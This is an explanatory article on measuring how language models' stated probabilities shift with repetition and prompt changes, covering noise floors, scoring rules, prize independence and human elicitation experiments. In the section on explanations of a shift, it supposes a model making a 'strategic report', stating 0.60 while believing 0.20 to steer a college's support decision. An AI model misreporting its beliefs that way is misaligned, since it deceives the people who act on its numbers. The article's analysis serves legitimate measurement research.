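# How much a language model's stated probabilities change on repetition and when the prompt changes

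## Stated probabilities and how their movement is measured

A large language model is a program that continues text, one small piece at a time. When a user asks how likely a student is to drop out of university, or a machine is to fail, the model can continue the text with a number such as 0.30. The chance of an event, as a model writes it in its reply, is called a *stated probability* or verbalised probability. A *stated confidence* is the stated probability that the model's own answer to a question is correct.

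Stated probabilities vary from one reply to the next. A user who sends the same question twice may get 0.30 and then 0.40. A user who adds a sentence about the consequences of a mistake may also get 0.40, although those consequences have no bearing on whether the student stays. One pair of replies is not enough to tell whether the added sentence caused the change. Finding out requires repeating the questions, setting a rule for how far apart two answers would be by chance, and identifying exactly what changed in the prompt (the text that the user sends).

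### Where the number comes from

A model handles text as *tokens*, which are words, parts of words or digits. At each step it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary and converts the scores into probabilities that sum to one. Software then draws a token by lot, in proportion to those probabilities, adds it to the text and starts again. *ConfTuner* (2025), which presents a method for training models to state their confidence, spells the step out for a reply of the form "Confidence: 80%". If f_i is the score for the number i, the chance that the model writes i, among the whole numbers from 0 to 100, is

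exp(f_i) / [exp(f_0) + exp(f_1) + … + exp(f_100)].

The 80 in the reply is one draw from this distribution.

In an invented example, a model gives probability 0.5 to writing "0.30", 0.2 to "0.35" and 0.3 to "0.40". Over repeated calls, the user sees three different answers even though nothing inside the model changes between calls. The long-run average of these answers is 0.34, which none of the replies contain. If the model reasons in writing before it answers, the random sampling of that reasoning also affects the answer, because two chains of reasoning can emphasize different facts and lead to different distributions for the final number.

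A setting called *temperature* controls how evenly the model's choices are spread across possible tokens. At temperature zero the software always takes the most likely token, so every reply in the invented example would be 0.30. The replies would look stable, because this setting hides the alternatives without removing them, as Messing (2026) points out in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*. Temperature zero can also make a small change look large. Suppose a rewording shifts the shares of replies giving 0.30 and 0.40 to 38% and 42%. The average rises by about 0.01, while the temperature-zero answer jumps from 0.30 to 0.40. In practice, output can still vary at temperature zero. Haase, Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues (2026), in *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks*, attribute the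 remaining variation to the way graphics processors run calculations in parallel and in batches.

Where a provider reveals token probabilities, a researcher can estimate the average stated probability from a single reply. In *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification*, Merdjanovska, Zaidan and Rücklé (2026) weight every possible tens and units digit by its probability and add the results. They treat the two digits as independent, an approximation that is tolerable because the tens digit contributes most of the value. On four classification datasets, the written numbers took at most 12 distinct values per dataset, while the weighted version took at least 630.

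The probability of writing the digits "70" is easy to confuse with *token confidence*, the probability of the tokens in the answer itself. Asked for the capital of Australia, a model might give the word "Canberra" a probability of 0.9 and then state a confidence of 0.7. Token confidence also depends on the preceding text, which is a good reason not to treat the 0.9 as the model's real belief and the 0.7 as a poor report of it. In *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, Kim and Kang (2026) took answers from five open models on four question-answering datasets, held each answer fixed, and measured its token probability after different preceding texts. The mean was 0.149 after the bare question and 0.732 after the prompt that had asked for a guess and a probability. The instruction in the prompt caused most of the effect on the comparison with stated confidence. In 8 of the 20 combinations of model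 and dataset, changing the preceding text switched which measure looked better calibrated. This weakens any general ranking of the two, including the finding of a review by Steyvers and Peters, cited in *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (2026), that stated confidence is less reliable.

A model's stated confidence is also only loosely related to its token probabilities. In *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026), summaries of the answer's token probabilities explained only 4.9% of the variance in stated confidence within a run, and 8.4% across runs. A study of stated probabilities therefore has to measure the stated numbers directly.

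### Four ways to change a prompt

*Training Language Models to Be Coherent Decision-Makers* (Yamin, Fernandes and colleagues, 2026) includes a test case in which a language model must give the probability that a 27-year-old student drops out. The student has no scholarship and passed none of nine first-year courses. A researcher can change such a prompt in several ways, and the model should not respond to all of them in the same way.

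New evidence should change the stated probability. If the prompt adds that the student was in hospital for most of the year and has since re-enrolled, a model that still gives the same number has probably failed to account for this information.

A rational agent's belief about an event does not depend on what is paid if it happens, a principle called *prize independence*. In the same test case, unnecessary academic support costs 100 and a missed dropout costs 1,000. The *decision threshold*, the probability above which providing support has the lower expected cost, is therefore 100 / (100 + 1,000), or about 0.091. Different costs would change the threshold and might change the best action, but they would not make the student more likely to leave. A prompt may also include a *scoring rule*, a formula that turns the stated probability and the actual outcome into a penalty or reward. Under a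 *proper* scoring rule, stating one's actual belief gives the best expected score. Under other rules a different number can score better, so a change in the stated probability does not necessarily mean that the belief changed.

A *control prompt* rewords the original prompt or adds text to it without giving any new information about the event or the stakes. For example, it might replace "drops out" with "leaves before completing the degree", or add an irrelevant remark. It measures how far the stated probability moves when neither the evidence nor the stakes have changed. For a related task, Yamin, Fernandes and colleagues wrote sentences that would work well as added text, such as one saying that the intervention takes about 45 minutes to carry out.

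The last kind of change is an instruction on how to reason, such as to think step by step, answer at once or consider the opposite case. Such an instruction adds no facts about the student, but it changes how much work the model does before it answers, and a better-considered estimate may reasonably differ from a hasty one. Its effect is hard to isolate when something else in the prompt changes too. Yamin and colleagues used one "answer only" instruction for prompts with and without payoffs, so the payoffs are nearly the only difference in that condition, although the payoff prompt also includes a request for a decision. In their step-by-step condition, they asked the model to think about the evidence, but in the prompt with payoffs they also asked it to work out expected values. Movement in that second comparison could come from the payoffs or from the longer instruction.

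The *prompt shift* is the change in the average stated probability when the prompt changes but the evidence about the event does not. Researchers measure it from the *reference belief*, which is the average stated probability from a prompt that contains the evidence but no payoffs, scoring rule or decision. Yamin and colleagues average five replies to get the reference belief, then open a fresh session for the prompt with payoffs. The *belief distortion* is the absolute difference between the reference belief and the probability the model states in that session.

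Each repetition of a question needs a separate session, because a model that can read its previous answer may copy it. Separate sessions also help when comparing a model's beliefs with its actions. In experiments with people, stating a belief can influence the action that follows, so Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, ask a model for its belief and its action in separate contexts.

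### Stability, calibration and coherence

A probability that holds still can be wrong, and a set of correct-looking probabilities can contradict itself. Three properties are in play here.

*Stability* is how little a model's stated probability changes when it is asked again about the same evidence. If the model answers 0.40 to ten identical prompts about the student, its answer is stable on repetition, regardless of what happens to the student.

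*Calibration* is agreement between stated probabilities and the frequency with which the events occur. If a model gives each of 100 students a 0.30 probability of leaving and 30 of them leave, it is calibrated on that group, but its forecasts can't identify which students need help. A standard way to measure both properties is to decompose the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it did not). As *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (2026) recounts, the score splits into calibration error (reliability), how well the forecasts sort cases (resolution) and the inherent unpredictability of the outcomes. For the 100 students, the first two are zero and the third is 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21.

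*Coherence* means that a set of stated probabilities follows the rules of probability. Suppose a model gives 0.40 to "the student drops out" and, in another session, 0.70 to "the student completes the degree". The two outcomes are mutually exclusive, so their probabilities should sum to at most 1.00, but these sum to 1.10. The model may give the same two numbers every time, so stated probabilities can be perfectly stable and still incoherent.

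Belief distortion measures how much a model's stated probability changes between two prompts, and calculating it doesn't require knowing the outcomes. A model with no distortion could still misjudge every student, and a large distortion doesn't show which of the two probabilities was closer to the truth.

### The noise floor

The measurement model behind most of this work is short:

answer = prompt average + sampling noise.

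The prompt average is the average stated probability over infinitely many replies to one prompt. The noise differs from reply to reply and averages zero. Its size is the *repetition spread*, the standard deviation of the stated probabilities when the identical prompt is sent several times in separate sessions. A standard deviation is the square root of the average squared distance from the average. When the average comes from the same r replies, statisticians divide the sum of squared distances by r − 1 instead of r. For replies of 0.30, 0.40, 0.35, 0.30 and 0.40, the average is 0.35, the squared distances sum to 0.01, and the spread is √(0.01/4) = 0.05.

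The *root-mean-square error*, or RMSE, is a similar measure for pairs of numbers. Each case, such as a student, has one number from prompt A and one from prompt B. To compute the RMSE, we square the difference between the two numbers in each case, average the squares over all cases, and take the square root.

Even if the two prompts have the same underlying average, the RMSE will not be zero, because replies vary on repetition. The *noise floor* is the RMSE that this variation alone would produce. Variances (squared standard deviations) of independent noise add when one number is subtracted from another, and averaging r replies divides the variance by r. If both prompts have the same spread s, the difference between a single reply and an average of r replies has variance s² + s²/r, so the floor is s√(1 + 1/r). The difference between two averages of r replies each has variance 2s²/r, so the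 floor is s√(2/r).

| Comparison | Noise floor | Floor when r = 5 | Prompt shift behind an RMSE equal to s |
|---|---|---|---|
| One reply against one reply | s√2 | 1.41s | None detectable |
| One reply against an average of r | s√(1 + 1/r) | 1.10s | None detectable |
| Average of r against average of r | s√(2/r) | 0.63s | About 0.77s |

The last column shows why an RMSE means little unless the reader knows the study's design. Suppose the spread is 0.05 and a study finds an RMSE of 0.05 between two prompts. If the study compared single replies with averages of five, chance alone would produce a slightly larger difference. If it compared averages of five with averages of five, the floor is only 0.032, and most of the difference is real. The expected squared difference equals the squared real shift plus the squared floor, so the real shift is √(0.05² − 0.032²), or about 0.039.

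Yamin and colleagues report the mean absolute difference in place of the RMSE, so their floor carries an extra constant. They compare one reply to the payoff prompt, with spread σ_C, against the average of five replies to the evidence-only prompt, each with spread σ_A. If the noise follows the bell-shaped Gaussian curve, its average absolute size is √(2/π), about 0.80, times its standard deviation. Hence

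floor = √(2/π) · √(σ_C² + σ_A²/5).

With both spreads at 0.10, the second root is √0.012 = 0.110 and the floor is about 0.087. A model whose belief never changed would therefore still show an average "distortion" of nearly nine percentage points. If the raw mean difference is 0.20, the excess over the floor is √(0.20² − 0.087²), or about 0.18. Plain subtraction would have given 0.11 and missed much of the real effect. When the raw figure is below the floor, the excess is set to zero.

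They measure both spreads. For the trained models, they sent 200 prompts a second time with a different random seed, and for the untrained ones they used the two replies per prompt that they already had. They gave each repetition its own seed because their software returns identical text for an identical prompt and seed, so a shared seed would have made the spread zero. Pooling over many prompts is also sensible, since a spread estimated from five replies to a single prompt is uncertain by roughly a third. They measured a floor rather than setting the temperature to zero because users of commercial models can neither see nor set the temperature.

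They call the floor "a reference, not a correction", and the caution is fair, because the excess calculated from it is exact only under certain conditions. For an RMSE, subtracting squares is exact as long as the noise is independent and its spread is known, whatever the shape of the noise. For a mean absolute difference, it is exact only if the shifts vary from case to case along a bell curve centred on zero. If every case in the worked example had moved by exactly 0.20, the method would have returned about 0.18, which is a small, conservative error.

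Round numbers are a bigger problem. In the experiments of Merdjanovska and colleagues, the model Qwen3-32B used only eight values across SST-2, a dataset of film-review sentences, and more than half of its answers were exactly 95%. Yamin and colleagues found that about half of all repeated pairs were identical when the models answered without reasoning, and they describe the Gaussian constant as approximate for that reason. The constant can make the floor too low. Suppose a model writes 0.30 or 0.40 with equal chance under both prompts, so that half of all pairs match. The true average gap between one reply and an average of five is 0.050, but the floor computed from repeated pairs is 0.039, and an excess of about 0.03 appears even though nothing has shifted. An excess of 0.03 may therefore be an artefact of round numbers, though an excess of 0.20 is much too large to be explained this way.

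The assumption of equal spread is also doubtful. *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models* (2026) cites evidence that repeated readings of token probabilities for "yes" and "no" vary most near the middle of the scale and least near 0 and 1. Stated probabilities may well behave the same way, since a number near 0 has less room to move. If so, a payoff that moved answers from 0.05 towards 0.40 would change the spread as well as the average, and a floor measured only on the evidence-only prompt would be too low. Measuring σ_C and σ_A separately, as Yamin and colleagues do, corrects for this on average, but not in each case.

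### What averaging removes

Suppose the repetition spread is 0.10 and a sentence about costs raises the average by 0.10 in every case. The expected RMSE is 0.173 with one reply per prompt, 0.118 with five replies averaged on each side, 0.104 with 25, and 0.101 with 100. More repetitions bring it closer to 0.10, the size of the prompt shift, but can't take it lower. A user who averages a hundred answers to one prompt has a precise estimate of what that prompt produces, but doesn't know whether another prompt with the same evidence would produce the same result.

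A small spread across repetitions does not show that a model's answers will hold steady when the prompt changes. In *When Stability Fails* (2026), models had to pick genes from a fixed table of results. Their choices differed markedly between prompts, even where repeating each prompt gave highly stable output. *Revealing what benchmark scores hide* (2026) compares the effects of rewording and repetition on questions with right and wrong answers. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, two answers from the model Qwen-3 8B differed in correctness 6.6% of the time when the wording was the same and 17.2% of the time when it was different. Rewording also produced more differences than repetition in 11 of 12 combinations of model and benchmark.

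Statisticians generalise the measurement model by splitting the variance of many answers by source. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, applies the law of total variance to test scores, which splits total variance into the variance between questions and the average variance between repeated answers to one question. Averaging over repeated answers shrinks only the second part. *CFOs Meet LLMs* (2026) reports a split of this kind for numerical forecasts. With three identical calls for each of 6,075 survey responses, roughly 96% of the variance lay between responses. The remaining 4% still corresponds to a standard deviation one fifth as large as the overall one. Because the calls were identical, this split doesn't measure the effect of changing the prompt. According to *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*, most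 benchmarks of stated confidence have the same limitation, since they use one template on the assumption that phrasing makes no difference.

Messing adds the prompt as a source in its own right. Leaving out his terms for temperature, for the choice of model and for leftover error, the variance of an overall average over N items, V prompt variants and R repetitions is

σ²_item/N + σ²_prompt/V + σ²_item×prompt/(NV) + σ²_repetition/(NVR).

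Each term shrinks only when the counts in its denominator grow. More repetitions reduce only the last term, and adding items does not reduce σ²_prompt/V. The third term, the interaction, covers prompts that move different items in different directions. If a sentence about costs raises half of the estimates by 0.10 and lowers the other half by 0.10, every estimate changes but the average over all students stays the same. Comparing overall averages would therefore miss the effect, which an RMSE or a mean absolute difference would detect.

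In large samples, the variance due to the prompt can be much larger than the rest. *Reliable but Design-Sensitive* (2026) starts with the sampling variance of 3,000 labels, p(1 − p)/3,000, then adds the variance due to run, task design and model in turn. At p = 0.5, sampling alone gives a standard error of 0.009. If the choice of prompt added a standard deviation of 0.03, the total variance would be about twelve times the sampling variance.

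The prompt's share of the variance depends heavily on what is measured. Haase and colleagues gave ten versions of a creativity task to 12 models, 100 times each. For the originality of the ideas, the prompt accounted for 36% of the variance and repetition within a model for 11%. When the same replies were scored by the number of ideas, the prompt accounted for 4% and repetition for 34%. Messing puts the share of the combined prompt terms at 2.7% for MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test, whereas *Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) finds that typos, padding and paraphrases account for up to half of the variance in correctness for a given model. None of these figures concerns stated probabilities, so none can safely be applied to them.

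*Brittlebench* ran each altered prompt only once, so its figure for the share of variance due to the prompt includes ordinary sampling noise and is an upper bound, as the paper acknowledges. When the number of calls is limited, repeating each wording more often means testing fewer wordings. Suppose the prompt and the repetition each contribute a standard deviation of 0.10 for a given event, and 100 calls are available. The average has a standard error of 0.10 if one wording is sent 100 times, 0.033 if ten wordings are sent ten times each, and 0.014 if 100 wordings are sent once each. Using a new wording for every call therefore gives the most precise average, but without repetition it is impossible to tell how much of the scatter comes from wording and how much from sampling. *Mapping from Meaning* (Cox, Xu and colleagues, 2025) splits a model's uncertainty into a paraphrase part and a sampling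 part, and tests several ways of dividing 6 and 12 samples between paraphrases and repetitions. One of these, six paraphrases with one reply each, can be used for averaging but not for estimating the split.

Averaging over prompts also assumes that they are versions of the same question. Messing requires variants to keep the task, answer format, level of reasoning and scoring method constant, and treats a switch from direct answers to step-by-step reasoning as a separate factor. Paraphrases meet these requirements, but a prompt that introduces a penalty needs its own condition because its effect is what is being studied. It should be tested alongside several neutral wordings, which show how much rephrasing alone changes the stated probability.

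## Theory: when a payoff or loss function should change the answer

Decision theory represents a rational agent's beliefs as probabilities of outcomes and, separately, its payoffs as *utilities*, which measure how good or bad each outcome would be for the agent. The agent calculates an action's expected utility by multiplying each outcome's utility by its probability and adding the results, then picks the action with the highest expected utility.

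### Why a belief should not depend on the prize

Theorists define a person's subjective probability through her choices, because it can't be observed directly. In 1963 Francis Anscombe and Robert Aumann did this by comparing uncertain events with chance devices such as coins. *Do Decision Makers Have Subjective Probabilities?* (Ronayne, Veneziani and Zame, 2022) illustrates the definition with a New Yorker and the chance of rain at noon, six months from now, in a village in Burkina Faso. Her subjective probability of that rain is 1/2 if she is indifferent between a ticket that pays a prize if it rains and a ticket that pays the same prize if a fair coin lands heads. The definition only works if she stays indifferent when the prize changes. If she were indifferent at $1 but preferred the coin at $20, her probability of rain would be 1/2 at the first prize and lower at the second.

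Anscombe and Aumann derive this property, prize independence, from their axioms. Leonard Savage, in *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954), assumes it as his postulate P4. The algebra is short. Suppose one ticket pays a good prize if event A happens and a worse prize if it doesn't, and another ticket pays the same two prizes depending on event B. The expected utility of the first ticket minus that of the second is

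[P(A) − P(B)] × [u(good prize) − u(worse prize)].

The second bracket is positive for any such pair of prizes, so the agent prefers the first ticket exactly when A is more likely than B. Higher stakes make the difference larger but can't change its sign.

An agent can break the rules of expected utility and still satisfy prize independence. In cumulative prospect theory, for example, people overweight small probabilities, but by an amount that doesn't depend on the prize. Ronayne and colleagues show that the same holds for one standard model of people who dislike unknown odds. Such a person might think the chance lies between 0.15 and 0.65, and she mixes the two ends in a fixed proportion whatever the prize.

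The main exception is *state-dependent utility*, where money is worth more in one outcome than in another. Suppose a homeowner gives a flood a probability of 0.2 and would value an extra dollar twice as much after a flood as in a dry year. A ticket that pays $1 if there is a flood is worth 0.2 × 2 = 0.4 to her. A ticket that pays $1 with chance r on a roulette wheel is worth r × (0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 1) = 1.2r. She is indifferent between the tickets when r is 1/3, so an observer who inferred her belief from her choices would get 0.33 instead of 0.20. If the factor of two varied with the size of the prize, so would the inferred belief. People may also care about the bet itself. Benoit, Dubra and Romagnoli, in *Belief Elicitation When More Than Money Matters*, found that their subjects wanted to bet on doing well and disliked betting on doing badly. Asking for the probability outright avoids both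 problems, provided that the person has no stake in the answer.

### The decision threshold

Payoffs do belong in the choice of action, and the threshold for supporting a student who may drop out follows from the costs of the two possible mistakes. A false positive, which is support for a student who would have stayed anyway, costs c_FP. A false negative, which is a dropout whom nobody supported, costs c_FN. Correct choices cost nothing. If the student drops out with probability p, support costs (1 − p)c_FP on average and doing nothing costs p·c_FN. The two are equal when

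p = c_FP / (c_FP + c_FN),

and above this threshold support is the cheaper choice.

If a false positive has a loss of 1 and a false negative has a loss of 10, the threshold is again 0.091, because the ratio is the same as for the 100 and 1,000 in the earlier example. If the losses are swapped, the threshold is 10/11, or 0.909. A college that puts the chance at 0.30 in both cases should offer support in the first, where the expected loss is 0.7 with support and 3.0 without it. It should not offer support in the second, where the expected loss is 7.0 with support and 0.3 without it.

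The same formula applies when a prompt states rewards. Yamin and colleagues explain in *Training Language Models to Be Coherent Decision-Makers* that subtracting each action's payoff from the best payoff available in the same outcome turns the rewards into losses.

A correct decision is weak evidence that the model's belief did not change. With a decision threshold of 0.091, its stated probability could rise from 0.30 to 0.80 without changing the best action, while a rise from 0.08 to 0.10 would reverse it. A study that records only decisions can therefore miss the larger change while detecting the smaller one.

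### The best number to report

Under a scoring rule, the stated number itself earns the penalty. Let p be the belief and q the reported probability, and count the outcome as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Under squared error the expected penalty is

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = p(1 − p) + (q − p)².

The report affects only the last term, which is zero when q equals p. The best report is the belief itself, which makes squared error a proper scoring rule. Under absolute error the expected penalty is

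p(1 − q) + (1 − p)q = p + (1 − 2p)q.

This is a straight line in q. If p is below one half, the line slopes upwards, so the best report is 0. If p is above one half, the best report is 1. If p is exactly one half, every report has the same expected penalty.

| Report, when the belief is 0.30 | Expected squared error | Expected absolute error |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| 0.30 | 0.21 | 0.42 |
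| 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.70 | 0.70 |

Absolute error is a reasonable way to score an estimate of a quantity such as a house price. Under this score, a forecaster's best report is the median of their distribution. A yes/no event takes only the values 0 and 1, so the median, and therefore the best report, is 0 whenever the forecaster thinks the event's probability is below one half.

A language model that minimised a stated absolute loss would push its answers to 0 or 1. If it keeps answering 0.30, it is reporting a belief instead of minimising the loss. Under squared error, reporting the belief also minimises the expected loss, so a stable answer can't show which of the two the model is trying to do. Squared error also gives only a weak incentive to be accurate. With a belief of 0.30, reporting 0.40 instead of 0.30 raises the expected penalty from 0.21 to 0.22.

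A model given an absolute-loss prompt could take "error" to mean the distance from the true probability instead of the distance from the outcome. Suppose it considers true probabilities of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.6 equally plausible. Its probability for the event is their average, 0.3, so the report that minimises the expected distance from the outcome is 0. The report that minimises the expected distance from the true probability is their median, 0.2. An answer near 0.3 would therefore look like a failure to minimise the loss when it mostly reflected a different interpretation of "error". A prompt that says the outcome is counted as 0 or 1 removes the ambiguity.

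### Four explanations of a shift

When a model's average stated probability changes after a payoff or loss function is added to the prompt, there are at least four possible explanations, and they have different consequences for anyone using the probability.

The model may be making a *strategic report*, meaning that its belief is unchanged but it states a different probability because it expects a better result from doing so. Absolute error gives it a reason to do this, and so can decision payoffs if someone else will act on the number. Suppose a model believes a student has a 0.20 chance of leaving. Supporting a student who would have stayed costs 1, and failing to support one who leaves costs 10, so support is the right choice for any probability above 1/(1 + 10), or about 0.091. If the model expects the college to support only students above 0.50, it can lower the expected cost by reporting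 0.60. If the model chooses the action itself and nobody scores its probability, it gains nothing by misstating it.

A *distorted belief* is a real failure of prize independence. The model treats dropping out as more likely because missing a dropout carries a heavy penalty, much as a worried parent may overestimate the chance of an accident because it would be terrible.

The stakes may also carry information. An insurer that charges a high premium for a house probably knows something about the house. If 20% of houses in a district flood, and the insurer charges the high premium to 60% of those and 20% of the rest, then by Bayes' rule the chance of a flood given a high premium is 0.12 / (0.12 + 0.16), or 0.43. A model that raised its probability from 0.20 to 0.43 after reading about the premium would be reasoning correctly. This would not violate prize independence, which holds the evidence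 fixed.

Finally, the model may react to *any added text*, whether or not it mentions costs. A longer prompt, a more formal tone or a few extra numbers could change the answer.

Changing the prompt further can separate most of these explanations, provided that any irrelevant text is as long as the costs it replaces:

| Explanation | Swap the costs of the two errors | Say that a lottery set the costs | Replace the costs with irrelevant text |
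|---|---|---|---|
| Strategic report to someone who will act on it | Shift should reverse | Shift remains | Shift disappears |
| Belief distorted by the stakes | Shift should change with the costlier error | Shift remains | Shift disappears |
| Stakes taken as evidence | Shift changes if the new costs suggest a different risk | Shift disappears | Shift disappears |
| Reaction to any added text | Shift stays about the same | Shift stays about the same | Shift remains |

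A strategic report and a distorted belief look alike in the table, but two further tests can help distinguish them. The first is to change the scoring rule. A strategic reporter moves to 0 or 1 under absolute error and reports its actual belief under squared error, a pattern that a distorted belief gives no reason to expect. The second is to check the model's action when the reference belief and the stated probability fall on opposite sides of the threshold for acting. Suppose the reference belief is 0.05, the threshold is 0.091, and the model states 0.40 after reading the costs. If the model still doesn't act, only its stated probability has changed, because a belief of 0.40 should lead it to act. This test assumes that the model can apply the costs correctly, so it also needs cases where the right action is clear to check that assumption.

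Researchers can also set the belief by stating the chance in the prompt. If the prompt says that an urn has a three in ten chance of being red, the answer is 0.30, and any other number is an error or a strategic report. Economists have run this test on people.

### What people do

Ronayne and colleagues tested prize independence on 1,441 workers from Amazon's online labour platform. Each worker made 21 choices between two boxes of 20 balls, knowing that a red ball drawn from the chosen box could win a prize. One box was half open, showing three red and seven yellow balls and hiding the other ten. The other box was fully open and held 2, 4, 6, 8, 10, 12 or 14 red balls. Workers made these seven comparisons for each of three prizes, $1, $5 and $20, and the computer picked one of the 21 choices to pay out. Someone who switches to the open box once it holds eight red balls puts the half-open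 box's chance of a red ball between 0.3 and 0.4. Under prize independence, the switch should come at the same number of red balls for all three prizes.

In the main sample of 1,200 workers, 67% switched at different places. Many had been careless, so the researchers dropped anyone who rushed, picked a plainly worse box or switched back and forth within one prize. Of the remaining 664, 47% still switched at different places. Postgraduate degrees and a platform badge for reliable work made little difference. In an easier version, 121 of the badge-holders saw one pair of boxes at a time and chose for all three prizes in a row, so they only had to tick the same side three times to be consistent. After the same screening, 30% were inconsistent.

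The evidence doesn't fully support Ronayne and colleagues' conclusion that about half of their attentive subjects have no subjective probabilities. No worker faced the same prize twice, so the experiment doesn't measure how often answers change when the question stays the same. A worker who finds two boxes equally good has no reason to answer the same way three times, and if she picks at random, her three answers will disagree three times out of four. Such ties could easily arise with these boxes. Someone who expects the hidden balls to resemble the visible ones would expect six red balls in total, and someone who expects half of the hidden balls to be red would expect eight. The experiment included one open box with exactly six red balls and another with exactly eight. The researchers argue that workers could scroll back and correct any mistake, but a worker who picked at random between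 equally good boxes would have no mistake to correct.

The direction of the shifts also fits chance better than any simple effect of the prize. As the prize rose, similar numbers of workers moved up, moved down and went back and forth. In the screened data from the main design, workers chose the half-open box an average of about 2.4 times out of seven at every prize level, so larger prizes did not make the group more optimistic or more pessimistic.

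In *Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility*, Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson (2022) used the urn method with students at the University of Pittsburgh. The students learned the chance that a red urn had been selected, such as three in ten, and then had to report it on a slider. A report of q gave them a probability of 1 − (1 − q)² of winning $8 if the urn was red and 1 − q² if it was blue. This rule uses squared error to set the chance of winning a fixed prize instead of an amount of money, so students who dislike risk have no reason to misreport. When the known chance is 0.3, a student who reports 0.3 wins 51% of the time if the urn is red and 91% of the time if it is blue. The overall chance of winning is 79%, which is one minus the 0.21 in the table of penalties. A student who reports 0.5 wins 75% of the time whichever urn it is.

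All students read that an accurate report would give them the best chance of winning. One group also saw the exact chance of winning for each possible report. That group reported a wrong number 41.5% of the time, compared with 21.7% in the group that didn't see the chances. The gap came from cases where the right answer was not 0.5, in which the error rates were 52.8% and 20.3%. The group that saw the chances tended to err toward 0.5. After each round, students in another group saw only what their own reports had earned, and their error rate rose from 21.7% in the first two rounds to 34.2% in the last two.

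These students knew the right number, so a distorted belief is an unlikely explanation. Some wrote afterwards that they had stayed near the middle to secure a 75% chance of winning either way. Others may have had trouble combining the two winning chances. When the right number was not 0.5, a calculator that combined the chances for them cut the error rate to 39.8%. And when Danz and colleagues asked 162 other participants to choose between the pairs of winning chances, without asking about beliefs, most failed to pick the best pair. So a description of a proper scoring rule can shift people's reports even though it gives them no reason to shift. A language model that moved towards 0.5 under squared error would be making the same mistake, but moving to 0 or 1 under absolute error would be correct because that rule rewards it.

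### The objection about payment

The people in these experiments earned real money, but a model told that its answer will incur a squared or absolute penalty does not actually incur one. Yamin and colleagues acknowledge in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* that it is hard to give a model a credible incentive or to justify assuming that it wants any particular payoff. They therefore designed their main tests to work without knowing what the model values, and chose squared error for their scoring prompt because it at least rewards reporting the true belief.

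The objection is strongest against conclusions drawn from stable answers. A model that keeps answering 0.30 under a stated absolute loss may be reporting its belief regardless of the loss, or it may be treating the loss as fictional. Instructing it to give the number with the lowest expected penalty would be a fairer test of whether it can minimise the loss. A change in the answer is harder to explain with this objection. If nothing is at stake, there is even less reason for a payoff to change the model's probability, and prize independence requires the same belief with or without payment.

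Some of the human results also reflect what people were told about payment, rather than payment itself. Danz and colleagues paid both of their main groups under the same rule and varied only how much they revealed about it, much like adding a sentence about scoring to a prompt. Healy and Kagel, in a slide presentation on eliciting beliefs, associate unpaid questions with more noise and more default answers such as 50%. But paying people does not guarantee better answers. Banko-Ferran, Burdea and Woon, in *A Horserace of Methods for Eliciting Induced Beliefs Online*, found that two standard payment schemes required significantly more mental effort than simply asking. A long description of a scoring rule might burden a language model in a similar way, which is a reason to compare it with an equally long description of something irrelevant.

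## Repetition studies: how much answers vary when nothing changes

We can attribute a change in a stated probability to a payoff only if the change is larger than repetition alone would produce. Zhu and Griffiths measured that variation early on, in *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models* (2024), using four models that are now several generations old: GPT-4, GPT-3.5-turbo and two sizes of LLaMA-2. The models judged 24 pairs of possible events in or by 2025. Half of the pairs were about the weather on a random day in England, and the rest were about politics and society, such as Greece leaving the European Union. For each pair, the models judged six combinations, including "A", "A and B" and "A or B", and could reply only with a number between 0 and 1. The researchers sent each prompt five times at temperature 1, which samples from the model's own probabilities without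 sharpening or flattening them.

The variance of the answers was highest when their average was near 0.5 and lowest when it was near 0 or 1. People's repeated judgements show the same pattern. Answers from models with more parameters varied less.

Zhu and Griffiths explain the curve with the *Bayesian Sampler*, a psychological model of how people judge probabilities. A person with an underlying probability θ imagines N cases, and the event happens in each with probability θ. She then adds β imaginary cases in which it happens and β in which it doesn't, which represent her prior assumptions, and reports the resulting proportion. Her answers have

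average = (Nθ + β) / (N + 2β)

variance = Nθ(1 − θ) / (N + 2β)².

With ten imagined cases and β = 1, an underlying probability of 0.30 gives an average answer of 0.33 with a spread of 0.12, and an underlying probability of 0.05 gives an average of 0.125 with a spread of 0.06. If we asked this person many times, the average of her answers would settle at 0.33 rather than 0.30, because the pull towards the middle is the same every time. The pull also makes her answers incoherent. The probability of A, plus that of "B but not A", minus that of "A or B", should be zero, but each of her answers carries an extra 1/12, so the result is 0.083 on average. The four models broke such identities in a similar pattern.

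The inverted U is weak evidence that language models work this way. Answers between 0 and 1 with average m can't have a variance above m(1 − m), and that limit is an inverted U when plotted against m, so many kinds of noise would produce the shape. Zhu and Griffiths acknowledge that a rival theory, in which people miscount the imagined cases, fits the answers about as well. Their argument connecting next-word prediction to the Bayesian Sampler also concerns the model's most probable answer, which doesn't vary, so it is more relevant to the average than to the spread.

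### Numbers for words such as "unlikely"

Newer models can give much more consistent answers, at least on an easy task. For *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?*, researchers asked 19 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5, to turn eleven expressions of likelihood into numbers from 0 to 100. They sent each prompt ten times at the provider's default temperature. Answers for "impossible", "even chance" and "certain" barely varied, even between models, and several of the larger models had near-zero variance for almost every word. Answers for "possible" varied most. They averaged about 51, compared with 37 in studies of people, whose answers tend to fall near either zero or fifty. The same models may vary much more when they forecast, because forecasting requires weighing evidence, whereas convention largely fixes what a word like "certain" means.

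A second prompt, which called for a number and a short explanation, usually lowered the variance. For "very unlikely", every model whose answers had varied substantially became more consistent. The models' answers also moved further apart from one another.

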